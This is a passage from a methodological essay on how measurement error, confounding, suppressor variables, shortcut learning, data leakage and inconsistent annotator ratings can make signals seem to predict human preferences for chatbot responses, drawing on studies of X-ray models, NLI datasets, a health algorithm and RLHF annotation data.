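Westfall and Yarkoni tested the remedy on data from 604 people who had completed two personality questionnaires and reported how often they did various things, which the researchers grouped into 60 kinds of behaviour. Three traits (extraversion, conscientiousness and openness) are supposedly the same in both questionnaires. In ordinary regressions, both versions of a trait nevertheless seemed to predict many behaviours independently, but the structural equation models showed almost no such cases. For neuroticism, which the two questionnaires define somewhat differently, the models still showed separate contributions to many behaviours.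 This is encouraging because it suggests that the method doesn't simply make every result insignificant.

The correction is accurate only if the reliability estimate is accurate. If the researcher in the worked example believes that the control has a reliability of 0.8 when the true figure is 0.6, the corrected partial correlation is 0.15 instead of zero. Researchers can easily overestimate reliability because repeated measurements by one method tend to share errors, as in the invented matrix of self-reports and timings. Brunner and Austin therefore recommend measuring each variable twice, preferably on different occasions and by different methods, so that the errors are more likely to be independent. A researcher with only one measurement can assume a range of reliabilities and check whether the conclusion holds across it. A structural equation model also can't correct for a confounding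 construct that nobody measured.

It needs more data, too. These are the approximate sample sizes that Westfall and Yarkoni found necessary for an 80% chance of detecting a real contribution when confounding is strong:

| True partial correlation | Perfect control | Control reliability 0.8 | Control reliability 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 80 | 180 | 1,200 |
| 0.2 | 200 | 400 | 2,300 |
| 0.1 | 800 | 1,600 | tens of thousands |

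A noisy control makes the model's estimate less certain, because the data show less clearly how much of the signal's association is due to the confounding construct. But in ordinary regression, a noisy control usually makes a significant result easier to get. When confounding is weak, the model's added uncertainty is small. Even with a control of reliability 0.4, about 1,000 people are enough to detect a partial correlation of 0.1.

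In some data the correction changes very little. *Double Machine Learning with Mismeasured High-Dimensional Controls* (2024) re-examines a gap in willingness to compete of about 19 percentage points between male and female students. After an earlier analysis corrected for error in measures of overconfidence and risk attitudes, the estimated remaining gap was only 0.63 points, with a standard error of 5.4. The new analysis used other controls and corrected other measures, so the two aren't directly comparable. In one version, its correction moved the gap only from 12.19 points to 12.11. Together, the analyses show that a researcher can't assume either that noise in the controls explains a result or that it doesn't.

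### Variables that cancel an error

In residual confounding, the signal is correlated with the criterion. A suppressor variable can improve predictions even when it is uncorrelated with the criterion, by cancelling an error in another predictor. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) gives a minimal example with two inputs, $x_1 = s + d$ and $x_2 = d$. The outcome depends only on $s$, and $d$ is an unrelated disturbance. On its own, $x_2$ doesn't help predict the outcome, but a model that has both inputs can calculate $x_1 - x_2$ and recover $s$ exactly.

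In Messick's example of a written history test, difficult wording lowers the scores of poor readers. Suppose that the criterion is an oral history exam, that reading skill is unrelated to historical knowledge, and that the two contribute equally to the variance of the written test. If knowledge correlates 0.6 with the oral exam, the written test alone explains 18% of the variance in the oral exam, a reading test alone explains none, and the two tests together explain 36%. The reading test gets a negative weight because, among pupils with the same written score, the poorer readers know more history. Someone who looked only at the weights might wrongly conclude that reading skill harms historical knowledge.

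Standard tools for explaining a model's predictions don't solve this problem. According to *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024), several popular methods consistently assign importance to suppressors, even though these have no association with the outcome. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) points out that the methods also fail to distinguish suppressors from confounders. Their results are correct in the sense that the model relies on the suppressor, but this doesn't show that what the suppressor measures has any bearing on the outcome.

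### A preference model with a noisy quality score

Suppose that annotators choose between two chatbot responses based only on quality. A preference model uses a language model's quality score for each response, and these scores contain error. A researcher adds a "values match" score, meant to measure how well each response fits the annotator's values. Better responses usually fit people's values better too, since most people value qualities such as honesty and care.

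In the worked example, $T_2$ is the difference in quality between the responses, $T_1$ is the difference in how well they fit the annotator's values, and $Y$ is how strongly the annotator leans towards the first response. With the same numbers as before, and assuming normal distributions, the noisy quality score predicts 65.4% of choices correctly. Adding the values score raises this to 66.5%. With 100,000 comparisons, this gain would clearly not be due to chance, and the researcher might well report that values influence choices over and above quality. But a perfect quality score would predict 70.5% of choices correctly, and adding the values score to it would not improve prediction.

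The same problem arises in logistic regression as in ordinary regression, and fitting a Bradley–Terry model to differences like these is a form of logistic regression. When Brunner and Austin tested logistic regression with 250 observations, a control of reliability 0.50, a signal of reliability 0.95 and a correlation of 0.90 between the constructs, they got a false positive in 957 of 1,000 simulations. Giving the model the full text of both responses doesn't help much. The text may contain everything relevant to quality, but the model still has to estimate quality from it, and errors in that estimate leave room for the values score to improve the prediction.

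Some signals are less prone to this problem. If a company assigns pairs of responses to annotators at random, an annotator's age can't be systematically related to which response in a pair is better. That makes $\delta$ zero, so noise in the quality score can't make age look like a reason for preferring one response. Age could still stand in for other facts about the annotator that the company measures badly, such as education.

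Suppression can occur in the same model. Suppose the quality score is too high for long responses, while the annotators don't care about length. Adding the word count would improve the predictions because the model could give it a negative weight to correct the score. The researcher might then report that annotators value brevity. This mistake would be even easier to make if the added signal were a "concision" rating instead of a word count.

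A second quality score would help if its errors were independent of the first one's. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) proves a version of this for groups of AI judges that score responses. A researcher might estimate each judge's error by subtracting a noisy quality score from the judge's score. Any error in the quality score then enters every difference and looks exactly like an error that all the judges share. With two quality scores, the researcher can calculate a set of differences from each and take the covariance between the two sets. The quality scores' errors drop out of that covariance if they are independent of each other and of the judges' errors. Two language models trained on similar data may well fail this condition, for instance by both overrating long responses. Careful human ratings would probably make a better second score.

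## How do confounds and leaked information produce accurate predictions?

A signal can mislead even when researchers have measured everything accurately. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) describes an experiment in which rats learned to navigate a maze whose walls differed slightly in colour, even though rats have very poor colour vision. The rats were smelling the paint. Once the experimenters controlled for smell, the rats could no longer tell the colours apart, so their earlier success in the maze had not measured colour vision.

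Machine learning models can succeed for the wrong reasons in much the same way, which Geirhos and colleagues call shortcut learning.

### Many rules fit the same data

Their simplest example is a small neural network that learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons are always at the top left or bottom right. The moons are also smaller. At least three rules therefore sort the pictures correctly, based on shape, the number of white pixels, or location. The network learned the location rule. It did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but no better than guessing when the researchers broke the link between shape and location.

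Researchers normally test a model on held-out data, which they set aside at random before training. This detects overfitting, where a model learns patterns that exist only by chance in the training data. Suppose most of the training pictures with a speck of dust happen to show stars. A model might learn to predict "star" whenever a picture has a speck, but specks in the held-out pictures are just as likely to appear with moons, so the model will do worse there. But the link between stars and corners comes from the way the researchers made every picture, so it also holds in the held-out pictures, and a model that relies on it passes the test.

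Geirhos and colleagues point out that even very large datasets usually contain many opportunities for shortcuts. For example, most photographs of cows show grass, so a model that recognises cows in a meadow may not recognise one on a beach.

The data also can't show which rule is right, because all three fit the pictures equally well. People expect a model to go by shape because they would do so themselves.

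### X-rays that identify the hospital

In *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. They had 158,323 X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of care providers in Indiana. Of the X-rays from Mount Sinai, 34.2% were labeled positive for pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of those from the NIH and 1.0% of those from Indiana.

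They measured performance by the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia a higher score than a randomly chosen X-ray without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model gives 1.

Zech and colleagues trained a model on X-rays from both the NIH and Mount Sinai. Its AUC was 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two hospitals, but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. A rule that ignored the images and ranked patients only by hospital had an AUC of 0.861 on the combined NIH and Mount Sinai test set, so knowing the hospital was enough to get most of the model's score. When the model was tested on each hospital separately, its AUC fell to 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH, because recognising the hospital doesn't help to rank patients who all come from the same one.

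The hospitals differed in many other ways, so Zech and colleagues also ran a more controlled experiment. They assembled five datasets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. The overall rate of pneumonia was always 5%, but they varied how the cases were divided between the hospitals:

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate, NIH | AUC, new X-rays from both | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
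| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more unequal the hospitals were, the better the models did on new X-rays from those hospitals and the worse they did in Indiana. Predicting pneumonia from the hospital alone gives an AUC of 0.50 in the equal dataset and about 0.76 in the two most unequal ones. Someone who chose a model by an ordinary held-out test would have picked the one with an AUC of 0.899, which did worst of the five in Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of its X-rays showed pneumonia, but the difference between the held-out and Indiana results was statistically significant for all four unequal datasets and not for the equal one.

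A separate network identified the hospital correctly for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays. One clue was a metal token that technicians place on the patient to mark left or right. But the network could also identify the hospital from most small regions of an image alone, so covering the token wouldn't have stopped it.

Using data from one hospital doesn't remove the problem. At Mount Sinai, a network could perfectly distinguish portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% versus 32.8%). Zech and colleagues noticed that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers only when they looked through the images themselves.

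If only these two hospitals will use a model, adjusting its predictions for their different pneumonia rates makes it more accurate but no better at recognising pneumonia in the lungs.

### COVID-19 and the worst case

During the COVID-19 pandemic, several teams took X-rays of infected patients from one source and those of uninfected patients from another. Any consistent difference between the sources then predicted infection perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, built models in the same way to see what the models learned. One of their datasets combined 408 X-rays of infected patients, gathered from scientific papers and websites, with 112,120 X-rays of uninfected patients from the NIH. The other dataset should have been less prone to this problem, because all its X-rays came from the same region of Spain.

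DeGrave and colleagues found that models trained on either dataset had AUCs above 0.99 on held-out X-rays from that dataset, but only 0.76 and 0.70 on X-rays from the other dataset. Guessing gives 0.5, so the models lost about half of their advantage over guessing. Simpler models also did worse on the other dataset. The gap remained when the researchers counted Spanish patients as infected only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 in the X-ray, so a difference in what the labels meant probably doesn't explain it.

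In one test of what the models relied on, DeGrave and colleagues swapped the text markers for left and right between an infected patient's X-ray and an uninfected patient's. The new marker raised the model's estimated probability that the uninfected patient had COVID-19 from about one in a million to 50%. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect.

Even a test on data from new hospitals can miss a shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues showed that models could recognise a patient's sex in both datasets. If infection were more common in one sex in both places, a model could use sex to predict infection, and its performance would carry over. Some of the performance that remained on the new data may therefore also have come from shortcuts. They concluded that real signs of disease accounted for only a minority of the models' total performance, which is plausible but rough, because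 they didn't measure how much of the remaining performance came from each source.

In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave and Janizek recommend that every institution in a study of these models collect X-rays of both infected and uninfected patients. This would at least keep a model from inferring the diagnosis from the source of an X-ray.

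### Good answers from half the question

Text data contain shortcuts too. In a task called natural language inference, a model reads a premise, such as "Two dogs are running through a field", and a second sentence called the hypothesis, and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis definitely true, possibly true or definitely false. Doing this properly requires reading the premise.

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, gave a simple classifier only the hypotheses. On SNLI, a widely used dataset, it was right 67.0% of the time, compared with 34.3% for always giving the most common answer. On MultiNLI, a more varied dataset, it was right about 53% of the time, compared with about 35% for the most common answer.

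The clues came from the way annotators had written the hypotheses. Each annotator received a premise and had to write one true sentence, one false sentence and one that was possibly true. To make a sentence false, they often used words such as "nobody" or "never". To make one true, they replaced specific words with general ones, such as "dog" with "animal". To make one possibly true, they often added a reason or purpose, which made the sentence longer. The example in the instructions had some of these features, which the annotators may have copied.

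Gururangan and colleagues then tested models that read both sentences. The best one got 86.5% of the SNLI test set right. It got 93.4% right where the hypothesis alone had been enough for the simple classifier, but only 72.7% where it hadn't. The model clearly used the premise as well, since 72.7% is far above chance. But its overall score exaggerated how well it could do the task. (Some of the harder examples may simply be ambiguous, in which case 72.7% is a little too pessimistic.)

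Deleting the easy examples doesn't reliably fix the problem. If researchers remove every false hypothesis that contains "no", the word will remain in the other two kinds of hypothesis and become a new clue. Gururangan and colleagues suggest balancing such words across the answers instead.

### Do better models still have this problem?

The shortcuts came from the data, so current models can learn them too, despite being far more capable than these old ones. Some reward models, for instance, rely on shortcuts of this kind.

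The clues remain when language models write the data. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) repeats the test on hypotheses written by three language models, and classifiers that see only the hypothesis again do well. Classifiers trained on one language model's sentences also do much better on another language model's sentences than on human ones, which suggests that language models share some writing habits. Value profiles and other signals written by language models may therefore contain the same accidental clues in the training and test data, even if a different model writes each set.

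SNLI itself still contains the old clues. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) describes a training method that gives less weight to examples where the hypothesis reveals the answer. Omitting this method lowered accuracy on SNLI by only 0.20 percentage points, so the standard test score is very weak evidence of whether a model was trained to resist the clues.

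Medical models are also sensitive to how researchers collect the data. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, tested a COVID-19 X-ray model on two sets of patients from one institution, collected over different but overlapping periods. Its AUC was 0.76 on the first set and 0.67 on the second. A shortcut could explain the drop, but so could a real change in the patients or the disease.

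### An accurate prediction of the wrong outcome

In all these examples, the criterion was roughly what the researchers cared about, but the models predicted it for the wrong reasons. A model can also be misleading when it accurately predicts a criterion that differs from what the researchers care about.

American health systems use commercial algorithms to select patients with complex needs for extra care. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined one widely used algorithm using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The intended construct was need for care, but the algorithm predicted health care costs. Costs are a convenient stand-in for need because they are recorded and sicker patients generally cost more.

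However, unequal access to care means the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally sick White patients. Across the whole sample, Black patients had 58% more active chronic illnesses than White patients (1.90 against 1.20 on average), but their care cost only 12% more. At the score where patients automatically qualified for extra care, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients averaged 3.8. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing this disparity would raise the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

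Predicting costs more accurately wouldn't have fixed this, because the bias is in the costs. A held-out test that used costs as the criterion would have missed the bias, and so would the same test at another hospital with similar inequalities. Obermeyer and colleagues could find it because they also had diagnoses and laboratory results.

In this example, race would help to predict costs among patients with the same illnesses, because the health system spends different amounts on Black and White patients. That gain in predictive power would not show that race measures medical need.

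### Leakage

Leakage can arise at any stage of a study, from collecting the data to testing the model. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, divide it into three groups:

- **No clean separation between training and test data.** Researchers may have no test set at all, leave duplicates on both sides, fill in missing values using both sets together, or choose the input variables by how well they work on all the data.
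- **Illegitimate features.** A model may use an input that stands in for the outcome. One study predicted high blood pressure partly from whether patients took drugs for high blood pressure.
- **Test data from the wrong distribution.** The test data may be older than the training data, come from the same people, or misrepresent the population. A study of autism, for example, left out the borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose.

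Kapoor and Narayanan put the pneumonia models in the last group, so what they call leakage overlaps with what other researchers call confounding. The choice of term matters less than the remedy, which for those models includes testing them at other hospitals.

They found published reports of leakage in 17 fields, affecting 294 papers. By May 2024, the running list on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields. One review on the list found problems in 156 of 171 papers on machine learning in law.

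These counts cover only fields where somebody looked for leakage, so they don't show how common it is across science. *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle* says the total is probably a vast underestimate, because systematic searches in many fields find leakage in most of the studies they sample. *Bridging Discovery and Treatment* (2025), a review of cancer biomarker research, still describes leakage as a recurring problem.

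Kapoor and Narayanan also re-analysed research on predicting civil wars. They found 12 papers that tested predictions on separate data and shared all data and code. Four of these claimed that complex machine learning models clearly beat logistic regression, a much older and simpler method. Only those four contained leakage. Three mishandled missing values, for example by filling them in for the training and test data together, and the fourth used stand-ins for the outcome as inputs.

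When Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did no better than logistic regression in three of the papers. In the fourth, their advantage in AUC fell from 0.14 to 0.01. The data-processing errors would have misled political scientists who took the original results as evidence that civil wars have complex causes that simple models miss.

### How preference data leak

Preference data can leak in all of these ways. For example, suppose a researcher tries 200 wordings of a "values" question and keeps the one that best predicts 400 test choices. If all 200 are worthless, each will be right about 50% of the time on average, but by luck the best will typically be right about 57% of the time. On new choices, its accuracy would return to about 50%. Because the researcher used the test choices to select the wording, they can no longer provide a fair test of how well it predicts.

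The same prompt can also appear in both the training and test data. Suppose annotators compare three responses, A, B and C, to one prompt. If A beat B and B beat C in the training data, a model can guess that A will beat C in the test data without having learned much about good responses in general. A signal with distinctive wording for each prompt, such as a generated list of relevant values, could make this guess easier by helping the model recognise the prompt.

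If researchers split the data at random by comparison, most annotators will also have choices in both the training and test sets. Suppose half of them choose the longer answer 70% of the time and half choose it 30% of the time, for reasons unrelated to their profiles. If the profiles are distinctive enough to identify individuals, the model can learn each annotator's habit from the training choices, and the loss on the test choices falls from 0.693 to about 0.611.

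The model would have to guess each new annotator's habit, and would be right about half the time. If it kept predicting 70% or 30%, its loss would be 0.780, which is higher than if it predicted 50% for everyone. Sorensen and colleagues avoided this problem by testing their value profiles on people who weren't in the training data.

Kapoor and Narayanan don't count it as leakage when the same people appear in both the training and test data, if the claim is about those people. So a company that only wants to predict its current annotators' next choices can test its model on them. But a claim that the profile measures values needs to hold for people whose habits the model hasn't learned.

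Signals recorded after the choice are especially likely to leak it. An annotator's written reason for preferring a response may name the winner. Response times can leak the choice less obviously. Suppose the timer runs until the annotator presses "next", and the interface asks for a written explanation only if the annotator chooses the second response. Long times then predict that choice very well because they include the time spent typing the explanation. A value profile can also leak the ratings it is used to predict, if the language model that wrote it had read them.

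Whether such a signal is legitimate depends on its use. A confidence rating that an annotator gives after choosing can't help predict a choice that nobody has made yet. But a developer could reasonably use it to decide how much to weight the choice in training.

### When both sides of the split share a confound

The test set may also come from a single batch of data collection, with the same instructions, recruitment and screen layout as the training set. A random split can't detect a confound in the batch, for a reason that is easy to state mathematically. If $P$ is the distribution that produced the batch and $q$ is the model's predicted probability, then the loss on $n$ held-out choices estimates the model's expected loss under $P$:

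$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} -\ln q(y_i \mid x_i, z_i) \;\approx\; \mathbb{E}_{P}\left[-\ln q(Y \mid X, Z)\right]$$

Overfitting makes the training loss lower than this expected loss, so held-out data reveal it. A confound is part of $P$, so it lowers the loss on both the training and held-out data.

Suppose a company asks annotators at two sites of equal size to choose between longer and shorter answers. The company praises thoroughness in the first site's instructions, and 90% of the annotators there tick a box labeled "I value thoroughness". It praises speed in the second site's instructions, and only 10% of the annotators there tick the box. Annotators choose the longer answer 70% of the time at the first site and 30% of the time at the second, whether or not they ticked the box.

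In the combined data, people who ticked the box choose the longer answer 66% of the time, and the others choose it 34% of the time. Adding the box to the model lowers the loss from 0.693 to 0.641 and raises accuracy from 50% to 66%. Any large random held-out sample from these sites will show the same gain, but the box does not predict which answer people choose within either site. At a third site with neutral instructions, where annotators choose the longer answer half the time whether or not they tick the box, the same model would have a loss of 0.747, which is worse than the 0.693 from guessing at 50%.

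## Are recorded human choices a sound measure of preference?

A signal can also predict choices well because choices can reflect things other than preference. Annotators get tired, misread questions and answer when they have no opinion, and a dataset doesn't distinguish these answers from considered judgments. Predicting a mistaken or arbitrary answer lowers the prediction loss just as predicting a preference does.

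Suppose one response in every pair is better, and rested annotators choose it 80% of the time. Tired annotators make half of the choices and click the left-hand response 70% of the time, whether or not it is better. The better response appears on the left half the time. A preference model takes as input which response is better and which is on the left. A researcher then adds the number of comparisons since the annotator's last break as a measure of fatigue. In this example, that number perfectly separates tired annotators from rested ones.

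| | Without the fatigue measure | With the fatigue measure |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on recorded choices | 65% | 75% |
| Accuracy on what annotators would choose when rested | 80% | 65% |

The loss on recorded choices falls from 0.625 to 0.556 only because the model has learned that tired people click on the left. The researcher might mistakenly conclude that people's tastes change as they gain experience. The model's predictions of preferences have become worse, even though it predicts clicks better. The fatigue measure would be valuable if the developer used it instead to discount clicks made by tired people.

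Criterion contamination, broadly defined, is anything in a criterion besides what it is supposed to record. It can come from the developer as well as the annotators. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) discusses reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains AI models on people's judgments of their outputs. OpenAI tended to reject prospective annotators for its InstructGPT model if they agreed with the designers less than 75% of the time. A signal that predicts the remaining annotators' choices may therefore partly be predicting the designers' tastes. That is fine if the annotators' job is to extend the designers' judgments, but not if they are supposed to provide independent evidence of what people want.

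### Answers without settled preferences

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should find out whether annotators' answers express preferences before deciding how to combine them. They divide answers into four kinds, and illustrate each with a person who gave different scores to the same chatbot response:

- A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no real opinion. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 out of 100.
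- A constructed preference is one that a person forms while answering, from whatever considerations come to mind. One person scored a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model as 87 and 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced one time and evasive the other.
- A measurement artefact comes from a fault in the measurement, such as a confusing task or a careless reading. A chatbot merely repeated a user's question, and one person scored this as 47 and 1.
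- A genuine preference reflects what the person values or likes, though it may still be unsettled. One person scored a chatbot's agreement with a political statement as 63 and 85.

The idea of non-attitudes goes back to the political scientist Philip Converse, who compared people's answers to the same survey questions at different times. On several political issues, the correlation between earlier and later answers was so low that many people seemed to have no stable opinion. Later research found that adding an "I don't know" option changes the distribution of answers considerably, which suggests that some people answer only because they feel expected to.

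The psychologist Paul Slovic developed the idea of constructed preferences, which is that people often form preferences in the process of answering a question. In some experiments, people choose option A over option B but rate B higher when they score each option on a scale. People also respond differently to a "90% survival rate" and a "10% mortality rate", although the two phrases describe the same risk. If preferences were always complete and settled before anyone asked, such changes in the question shouldn't matter.

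Constructed preferences can still be informative. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who chooses A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, and that a developer can reasonably train a model on it. But a signal that records the context might predict when the person won't choose A without measuring anything lasting about them.

### How often do people contradict themselves?

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent ratings in two datasets. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues had 1,500 people talk to chatbots and score the responses with a slider from 1 to 100. In *PluriHarms* (2026), Li, Mire and colleagues had 100 people score 150 prompts from 0 (benign) to 100 (maximally harmful).

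To find comparable ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues turned texts into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent their meaning. They counted two texts as similar if their embeddings had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 in PRISM or 0.7 in PluriHarms, where 1 is the maximum. If one person's scores for a similar pair differed by 15 points or more, they called the pair inconsistent. By this standard, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent.

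These rates probably overstate how often people contradict themselves, because similar texts can deserve different scores. Of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs, 135 had identical prompts, but only 65 of those also had identical responses. An appendix reports a much higher PRISM rate using the same two thresholds, 54.9% of 43,933 pairs. This larger pool probably includes many different responses to the same message, which people would likely score differently.

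The PluriHarms figure has a similar problem. Li and colleagues had a language model write versions of each prompt that differed in harmfulness, and the final set could include two versions of the same prompt. The 673 observations come from seven pairs of prompts, and Ghafouri and colleagues judged only three of these pairs to be equivalent. In one of the other four, they expected people to find a question about pupils' personal details more harmful than one about how a school records grades. About 106 of the 240 differences went in the direction they expected.

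Their closer analysis of PluriHarms is more convincing. On the three equivalent pairs, the two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of observations. One person gave 100 to a request for instructions to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a similar request in different words. On the other four pairs, the ratings differed by more than 15 points in the wrong direction in 7.9% of observations. Together these make up 78 of the 673 observations, or 11.6%. One researcher decided which pairs were equivalent and which direction was right, so another might get a somewhat different figure.

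For PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues narrowed the 136 pairs to 44 in which the prompt, response and model were the same. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. These pairs had already been selected for differing by at least 15 points, so the 57% classified as non-attitudes is a share of the contradictions, not of all ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that they can't estimate how common non-attitudes are overall.

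They also found that all 18 contradictions about greetings and similar small talk were non-attitudes, and took this as evidence that their categories are meaningful. But this result follows partly from their method, because one of their criteria for a non-attitude was that nobody could plausibly have a preference about the content, and they had already judged this to be true of greetings.

PRISM's design could also explain some of the contradictions. People first scored responses from up to four models together, then continued talking to the highest-scoring model. The same greeting might get 100 beside three poor responses and 50 beside three good ones. In later turns, people scored two responses from that model side by side, so some identical responses may have appeared on the same screen. Different scores for those wouldn't show that a preference had changed over time.

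*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), which examines whether people prefer chatbot responses that use stored information about them, gives clearer evidence from a proper retest. Ten participants judged 75 pairs of responses again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response 68.0% of the time. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called one response "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better".

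This limits how well any model of stable preferences could do. Suppose that each person leans towards one response in every pair, and that the two sessions are independent apart from this leaning. If every leaning is 80% to 20%, the same choice will come up twice in $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 68\%$ of cases. Even a model that knew everyone's leanings perfectly would then predict only 80% of the choices, and if some leanings are stronger than others, it would do slightly worse. A signal could push accuracy past this limit only by predicting what changed between sessions, such as mood or tiredness. (With ten people and 75 pairs, the limit itself is very uncertain.)

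### Who does the filter remove?

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that removing inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. This would matter a great deal to a company that trains a safety system on majority verdicts. But the filter didn't use the contradictions described above. It used an "inconsistency ratio" for each annotator $a$ and harm theme $t$, such as privacy or self-harm:

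$$\text{Inconsistency}_{a,t} = \frac{\text{variance of } a\text{'s scores within theme } t}{\text{average variance of equally large random sets of } a\text{'s scores}}$$

A ratio near 1 means the annotator's scores vary as much within a theme as across unrelated prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret this as a sign of weak or absent preferences, but it could also reflect careful judgment. Suppose every theme contains equal numbers of mild and severe prompts. An annotator who scores every mild prompt 10 and every severe prompt 90 has a ratio close to 1. An annotator who scores every privacy prompt 10 and every self-harm prompt 90, regardless of severity, has a ratio of 0. The filter would keep the second annotator and might remove the first.

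Annotators with below-median ratios scored prompts 13.2 points higher on average than the others, and the correlation between the ratio and the average score was −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency makes harm judgments too permissive. But by keeping the below-median group, the filter may instead select people who react strongly to certain topics. Either way, keeping only the stricter half will change some verdicts from "harmless" to "harmful".

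The 18.6% figure also calls for caution. In an appendix, Ghafouri and colleagues describe simulated panels of five annotators, which classified a prompt as harmful if scores were above 50. Panels of only low-ratio annotators reached a different verdict from panels drawn from all annotators on 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%), and panels of only high-ratio annotators did so on 11. The 18.6% seems to come from adding the two counts together (28 of 150). Li and colleagues also deliberately chose many borderline prompts, whose verdicts change easily. A comparison with randomly chosen halves of the annotators would show how many changes to expect by chance.

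### Consistent answers to different questions

Even perfectly consistent annotators may be answering different questions. For example, Ghafouri and colleagues note that one annotator might take "helpful" to mean "informative" and another "emotionally supportive". Suppose a user can't sleep, and one response lists treatments while the other offers sympathy. The annotators may choose different responses even if they agree on which is more informative and which is more supportive.

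In psychology, a measure has measurement invariance if it works the same way for different groups of people. A question that uses the word "helpful" lacks invariance if different groups interpret the word differently. Repeating the question wouldn't reveal the problem, because each annotator would interpret the word as before and give the same answer, so a full validation study should include invariance checks as well as retests. If each interpretation is more common in some countries than in others, adding each annotator's country to a preference model will improve its predictions. A researcher might then report that the countries have different values and build a personalised model, when the remedy was to ask a clearer question.

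*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) shows that annotators can be consistent in their own ratings without agreeing closely with each other. Annotators rated how similar pairs of responses were on a five-point scale, then re-rated some pairs after a substantial delay with the responses in reverse order. No rating moved by more than one point. Yet annotators agreed only modestly with each other about similarity of meaning, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.329 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). They may have defined "similar in meaning" differently, or shared a definition but applied it differently. The stable ratings show that the contradictions in PRISM aren't typical of every annotation task.

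### Could better models or more data solve the problem?

Ghafouri and colleagues discuss, among other objections, the suggestion that developers could extend their models of noise to include artefacts, and they support this approach. It works well when something separates the artefact from the preference. If a company randomises which response appears on the left, for example, a model can estimate how often people click left regardless of content. Separating the two is much harder if annotators favour long responses. Some may value detail and others may assume without reading that longer is better, and both groups make the same choices. The developer would need other evidence, such as what annotators choose when they first have to answer questions about both responses.

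Another objection is that errors cancel out when companies average many ratings. The three equivalent pairs in PluriHarms suggest that this is true of some errors but not others:

| Subject of the two prompts | Average scores | People whose scores differed by more than 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding weaknesses in software | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
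| Overriding reactor safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

Many people scored the two software prompts very differently, but they disagreed about which was worse, so the averages are almost the same. The averages for the reactor prompts differ by 15 points. Either the wording influenced people in the same direction or they saw a real difference between the requests. Adding annotators would only make the estimate of the 15-point difference more precise.

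Averages can be very reproducible without being valid. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of people's preferences about advertising in chatbot responses, repeatedly split its data into random halves and compared the results. The reliability was 0.975 for labeled advertising and 0.966 for unlabeled advertising. This is good evidence that the averages are stable, but an artefact that affected most annotators would appear in both halves and also raise the reliability.

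A simpler explanation for the contradictions is inattention. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that PluriHarms excluded people who failed attention checks, and that the rest distinguished clearly harmless prompts from clearly harmful ones. They also found that age, education, politics and other recorded traits explained almost none of the differences in the inconsistency ratio, so a company couldn't easily screen for inconsistent people. But someone can pass an attention check and still lose concentration by the hundredth prompt, and a score of 0 for a dangerous request looks more like a slip than a constructed preference. The distinction matters less for interpreting a predictive gain, because a signal that predicts slips isn't measuring preference either.

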